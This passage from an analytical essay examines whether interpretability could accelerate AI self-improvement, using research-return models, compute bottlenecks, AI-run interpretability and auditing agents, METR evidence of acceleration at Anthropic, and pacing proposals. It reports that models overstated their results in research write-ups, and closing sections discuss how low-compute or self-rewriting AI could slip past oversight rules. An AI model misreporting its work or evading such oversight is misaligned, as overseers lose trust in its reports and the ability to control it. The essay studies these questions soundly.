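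Eth and Davidson measure the difference with a number r, which is how many times software doubles each time the cumulative research effort doubles:

S ∝ Rʳ

S is the level of the software and R is all the research ever done on it. To double S, researchers must multiply R by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. Twice as many AI researchers share that work, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

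2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1, every doubling takes equally long and growth is exponential. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before. If r is 3, each doubling takes 37 per cent less time than the one before, so if the first takes 30 days, the next three take about 19, 12 and 8 days.

Researchers can estimate r by comparing how fast a field's workforce and its efficiency have grown. All but the last of these central estimates come from Epoch AI.

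| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve SAT problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general (Eth and Davidson's rough figure) | 4 |

Most of these figures leave out better prompting, fine-tuning and new abilities, so Eth and Davidson raise them somewhat, to between 1 and 4 for today's AI. They then lower the estimate to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers made the historical gains while their supply of chips was growing. They put the chance that progress would accelerate on fixed hardware at 30 to 60 per cent.

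The cut may be too small. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that most of the historical gain in language models came from an invention whose value grew with compute, then much of the apparent return to research came from buying more chips. On fixed hardware, r could then be near the bottom of the range, where progress fades.

### A tenfold gain compared with a higher r

The table below compares three companies whose AI does all their research on fixed hardware. The figures are invented but fit Eth and Davidson's formula. Each company's software starts at level 1 and is on course to double in 30 days. The second company also gets a tenfold efficiency gain on the first day, the size Hobbhahn and Chan imagined from understanding superposition. The third gets no such gain, but its r is 1.1, compared with 0.7 for the other two.

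| Time | r = 0.7 | r = 0.7 with a 10× gain | r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 months | 5 | 21 | 9 |
| 6 months | 14 | 38 | 150 |
| 9 months | 27 | 60 | 6,500 |
| 12 months | 46 | 89 | 2,000,000 |

The second company is ahead of the third for a little over four months. Its tenfold gain gives it a head start of about five months over the first company, and its lead over the first shrinks from 10× to less than 2× within the year.

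This calculation assumes that the tenfold gain uses up improvements that ordinary research would have found. If understanding leads to an improvement that ordinary research would have missed, all the ordinary improvements remain to be found, and the company has ten times as many AI researchers to look for them. Its next doublings take about 3, 4 and 5 days, and after twelve months its software is at 63,000. That is nearly five years of combined progress at the historical rate. Each doubling still takes 35 per cent longer than the last, so progress slows, but only after a jump. Whether trial and error would have found the same improvement therefore matters much more once AI does the research.

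Raising r would take more than a one-time gain in research productivity. Suppose interpretability made every experiment ten times as informative, which is roughly what Olah hoped for. Research would go ten times as fast, but each doubling would still take longer than the one before. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same distinction with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. It compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress gets harder, and improvements compound only if the number is above 1. Higher research productivity can speed up progress without changing which side of 1 the number is on. The number can also rise above 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate. To raise r, understanding would have to keep deepening as AI improved, for example because each generation of AI could explain its successor more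 fully than it had been explained by its predecessor.

The effect on research also depends on whether AI systems become more efficient or more capable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models better technology as both increasing the research that a given chip can do and shrinking the share of research tasks that only people can do. The tasks are complements, so a shortage in one limits overall progress, and even a million copies of an AI would have to wait for people to do the tasks that the AI can't. RicG's replacement of network parts with code would mainly reduce the compute each copy needs, so it would speed up research much less before full automation than after it.

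### When ideas need chips

AI researchers test ideas by training models. If a useful test takes thousands of chips for a week, a company with a thousand times as many AI researchers has a long queue for the same machines. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can stand in for another. With equal weights, research output is

Y = (½ Lᵖ + ½ Cᵖ)^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ

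Suppose research labour (L), human or AI, grows a thousandfold while the compute for experiments (C) stays at 1. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, is 2, output grows 266-fold. If σ is 0.5, output less than doubles, however much labour grows.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted functions of this kind to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labour and compute came out as substitutes in one version, but as strong complements in the other, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments. The same data can therefore support either forecast, depending on whether experiments must be nearly as large as the best models to be worth running.

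Eth and Davidson think AI systems doing research could work around a shortage of chips. They could find design errors before a run starts, stop it as soon as the answer is clear, and work more on prompting and tools, which need little compute. Efficiency gains also reduce the compute each experiment needs. However, if the leading models keep growing more capable, experiments on small models may reveal less and less about the leading ones.

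The months it takes to train each new model are a separate obstacle. Developers could spend part of every efficiency gain on shorter runs. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes k times as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into

2 / (1 − k)

months, which is 8 months if k is 0.75 and 20 months if it is 0.9. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it, although the efficiency that a company spends on speed isn't available for making its AI smarter.

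### Predicting a result without the run

Interpretability could help in a way that extra researchers can't, because someone who understood why one design works better than another could reject most candidates without training them.

Developers can already predict some results of large training runs from small ones, without understanding the networks. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI forecast certain properties of GPT-4 from runs that used less than a thousandth of the compute. Such forecasts extend a curve for a method the developer has already chosen. A new architecture has its own curve, and a small run may not show its slope. In Gundlach and colleagues' tests, AdamW's advantage over SGD stayed about constant with scale, while the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM kept growing. With a theory that explained the difference, a researcher could judge which small results were worth a large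 run.

The value of such a theory depends on how tight the bottleneck is. Suppose a company spends 80 per cent of its experimental compute on large test runs, and a theory makes nine out of ten of them unnecessary. It can now reach the same findings with 28 per cent of the compute, as if it had 3.6 times as many chips for experiments. If σ is 0.5 and labour is plentiful, research output also rises by a factor of nearly 3.6. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a milder formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

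labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

and there the gain is 1.8×. Understanding is therefore worth most where sceptics expect the feedback loop to stall. But a factor of two or four is still a one-off gain, unless the theory improves as fast as the questions get harder.

Interpretability researchers study networks after training, and their methods cannot yet be used to assess a design that nobody has trained. For that, their findings would have to carry over from old networks to new ones and from small networks to large ones. Induction heads are encouraging because they appear in Transformers of many sizes, but the toy tests behind H3 only imperfectly predicted language performance. Even a theory that worked would replace only the experiments, and the company would still have to train the final model.

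Eth and Davidson mention a more radical way out. If AI research labour became abundant while compute stood still, the field might abandon training altogether and design AI systems explicitly. They acknowledge that this would reverse the trend behind Sutton's bitter lesson. But they argue that general methods with more computing power won for decades because computing power was growing exponentially and the number of researchers wasn't. If research labour grew faster than compute instead, methods that require a lot of thought would become more competitive. This gives the overhang argument a missing reason why people or AIs would start writing out networks by hand when nobody finds it worthwhile today, though it doesn't show that there are short programs for them to find.

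### Interpretability done by AI

If explaining a network mostly takes patient labour, AI can do a lot of it. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2, and many later projects have followed the same pattern. One AI reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description, such as "names of rivers". Another uses only that description to predict where the feature will be active in new text. The description scores higher the more closely the predictions match the feature's actual activity.

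The work is cheap, at about 9 cents per attention head for Hayes and colleagues' programs. Anthropic guesses that a small model has a billion features. If each feature cost the same to describe, the total would be $90 million. A leading developer could afford that, but the result would be descriptions of individual features with no explanation of how they work together.

A description may also score well without showing anything the network has learned. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap and colleagues applied the method to Transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. The descriptions scored about as well as those for trained networks, probably because the features reflected patterns in the text itself. A stricter test is to change a feature and watch the output, or to replace the part of the network being explained with its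 explanation, as Hayes and colleagues did.

In 2025 Anthropic also had AI agents play a version of Olah's auditing game, in which they tried to find a flaw deliberately planted in a model. They could question the model and inspect its features. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the root cause in 13 per cent of attempts, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. The agents knew there was a flaw to find, and an agent can pass this test by spotting a suspicious feature without working out how the model computes anything.

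Explaining a computation from start to finish is harder. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular answers, and got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a prompt of a few dozen words took a person hours to understand. AI agents could do this work faster, but speed alone wouldn't explain the other three-quarters, where the tools failed to capture enough of the computation. Models have become much more capable since then, so the share that agents can explain has probably grown. But Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's 2026 result suggests that most of the detail is still unexplained.

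### Faster work and new ideas

AI agents are now good at carrying out research that somebody else has planned. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled human if the model has a 50% chance of completing it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

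OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports how AI agents performed on real research work. In October, agents completed without help an estimated 46 per cent of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing code to serve models. People had already decided that all of these tasks were worth doing.

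People with better models also work faster. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours making a training script run as fast as possible, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group matched the other group's final result after 4.4 hours, a 1.8× speed-up. A whole research programme may gain less, because it has no single number to improve. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output at Anthropic, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

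The results are much weaker when the AI has to supply the idea. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method.

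In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent the central questions of two unpublished papers and had the papers' authors review what it produced. One question, close to interpretability, was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. According to Clark in *Import AI 467*, the agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, solved the engineering problems but committed to a few lines of research very early and had trouble abandoning those that weren't working. The reviewers rejected both of the agent's papers and found nothing new in either. Two papers are a tiny sample, but METR got a similar result. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

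*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples by taking the low-hanging fruit. The robot saves a great deal of time, but the amount it picks is little evidence of whether it will ever reach the top of the tree.

The main evidence against a firm line between execution and insight comes from mathematics, where an AI found a faster method for 3-SAT that most experts had thought impossible. This was certainly a new idea, but mathematicians had already posed the question, and a computer could check the answer at once. By contrast, checking a proposed learning algorithm takes a training run, and there may be no agreed test for a proposed explanation of a network. AI will probably speed up the labelling and testing of network parts well before it produces a theory that could guide design. The results so far could be out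 of date within a year, since models are improving quickly at the kinds of tasks METR can score.

### Signs of acceleration at Anthropic

The best public evidence on whether the loop has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. As Lorica (2026) summarises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4× if models from other companies are included.

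METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop a further speed-up, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it withheld the information because it could speed up other AI developers. If interpretability contributed to the acceleration, the public version might not show it.

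Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the doubling as evidence against the strictest view of compute bottlenecks. On that view, extra labour achieves almost nothing unless compute grows faster too, but he says only labour sped up. He still thinks bottlenecks could appear later, and that progress may depend on algorithms that work only at scales nobody has reached. He expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, even without a self-reinforcing loop.

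Tadepalli questions the premise about compute, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more chips for experiments. If Anthropic increased its research compute in proportion, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. The two accounts differ on how fast Anthropic's experimental compute has grown, a figure the company has not made public.

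Neither account shows that the loop sustains itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reserves the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for cases where AI speeds up progress with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs, and Anthropic's training compute was still growing. In a note on that paper, METR (2026) lists bottlenecks in data, training compute and experiments that could make an acceleration fade, but does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. The most uncertain quantity in the model is how much a more capable AI raises the rate of algorithmic progress. METR (2026) thought, with some uncertainty, that full automation was probably beyond Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November.

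### Would a slowdown catch a gain that needs little compute?

In July 2026 about 1,300 employees of AI companies, including the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that Clark reprints in full. They said that AI research may soon be automated and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and political tools that the whole field could use to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

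The letter doesn't specify the tools, and whether they could detect a gain from understanding depends on which ones are chosen. Eth and Davidson point out that most proposals for governing AI focus on hardware, for example by tracking chips or requiring safety tests above some amount of training compute. A design that needs a thousandth of the compute would fall below any such threshold set for today's models. Eth and Davidson suggest that developers also measure how fast their software is improving, report the rate to trusted outsiders, and commit to precautions before it exceeds a limit such as five times the recent pace. Measuring progress this way would reveal a large efficiency gain from any source, as long as the developer reported it.

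Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He also wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, but he opposes a general pause.

The compulsory wait between generations would greatly slow a loop driven by ever-shorter training runs. In Eth and Davidson's calculation, any number of generations can fit into eight months. A 60-day wait would allow at most six generations a year, and a 90-day wait at most four. Progress could still be fast. If each generation tripled the level of the software, that level could rise by a factor of up to 729 in a year with the 60-day wait, or 81 with the 90-day wait.

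The wait would not prevent a single large gain, because it limits how often AI can take a step but not the size of the step. If understanding produced a model a thousand times as efficient, the company could have it on the first day, but the rule would give evaluators two or three months to study it before it could work on a successor. The rule applies according to how strong a model is, so it would cover a design that used very little compute, provided somebody tested it.

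The rule would be harder to apply to an AI that rewrote itself as code, as in RicG's scenario. The AI would improve through many small edits with no new training run, and perhaps no single version would be "much stronger" than the one before. Regulators would have to compare each version with the last one they had approved. Evaluators inside the laboratory could do this, since they could see the AI's performance rising while the training clusters did other work.

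They would have to be in the right laboratory, and if Byrnes is right that ten data-centre chips could train a human-level system, that laboratory might belong to a small group that no law on frontier companies covers. Neither proposal would cover such a group unless it extended well beyond the companies that now build the largest models.
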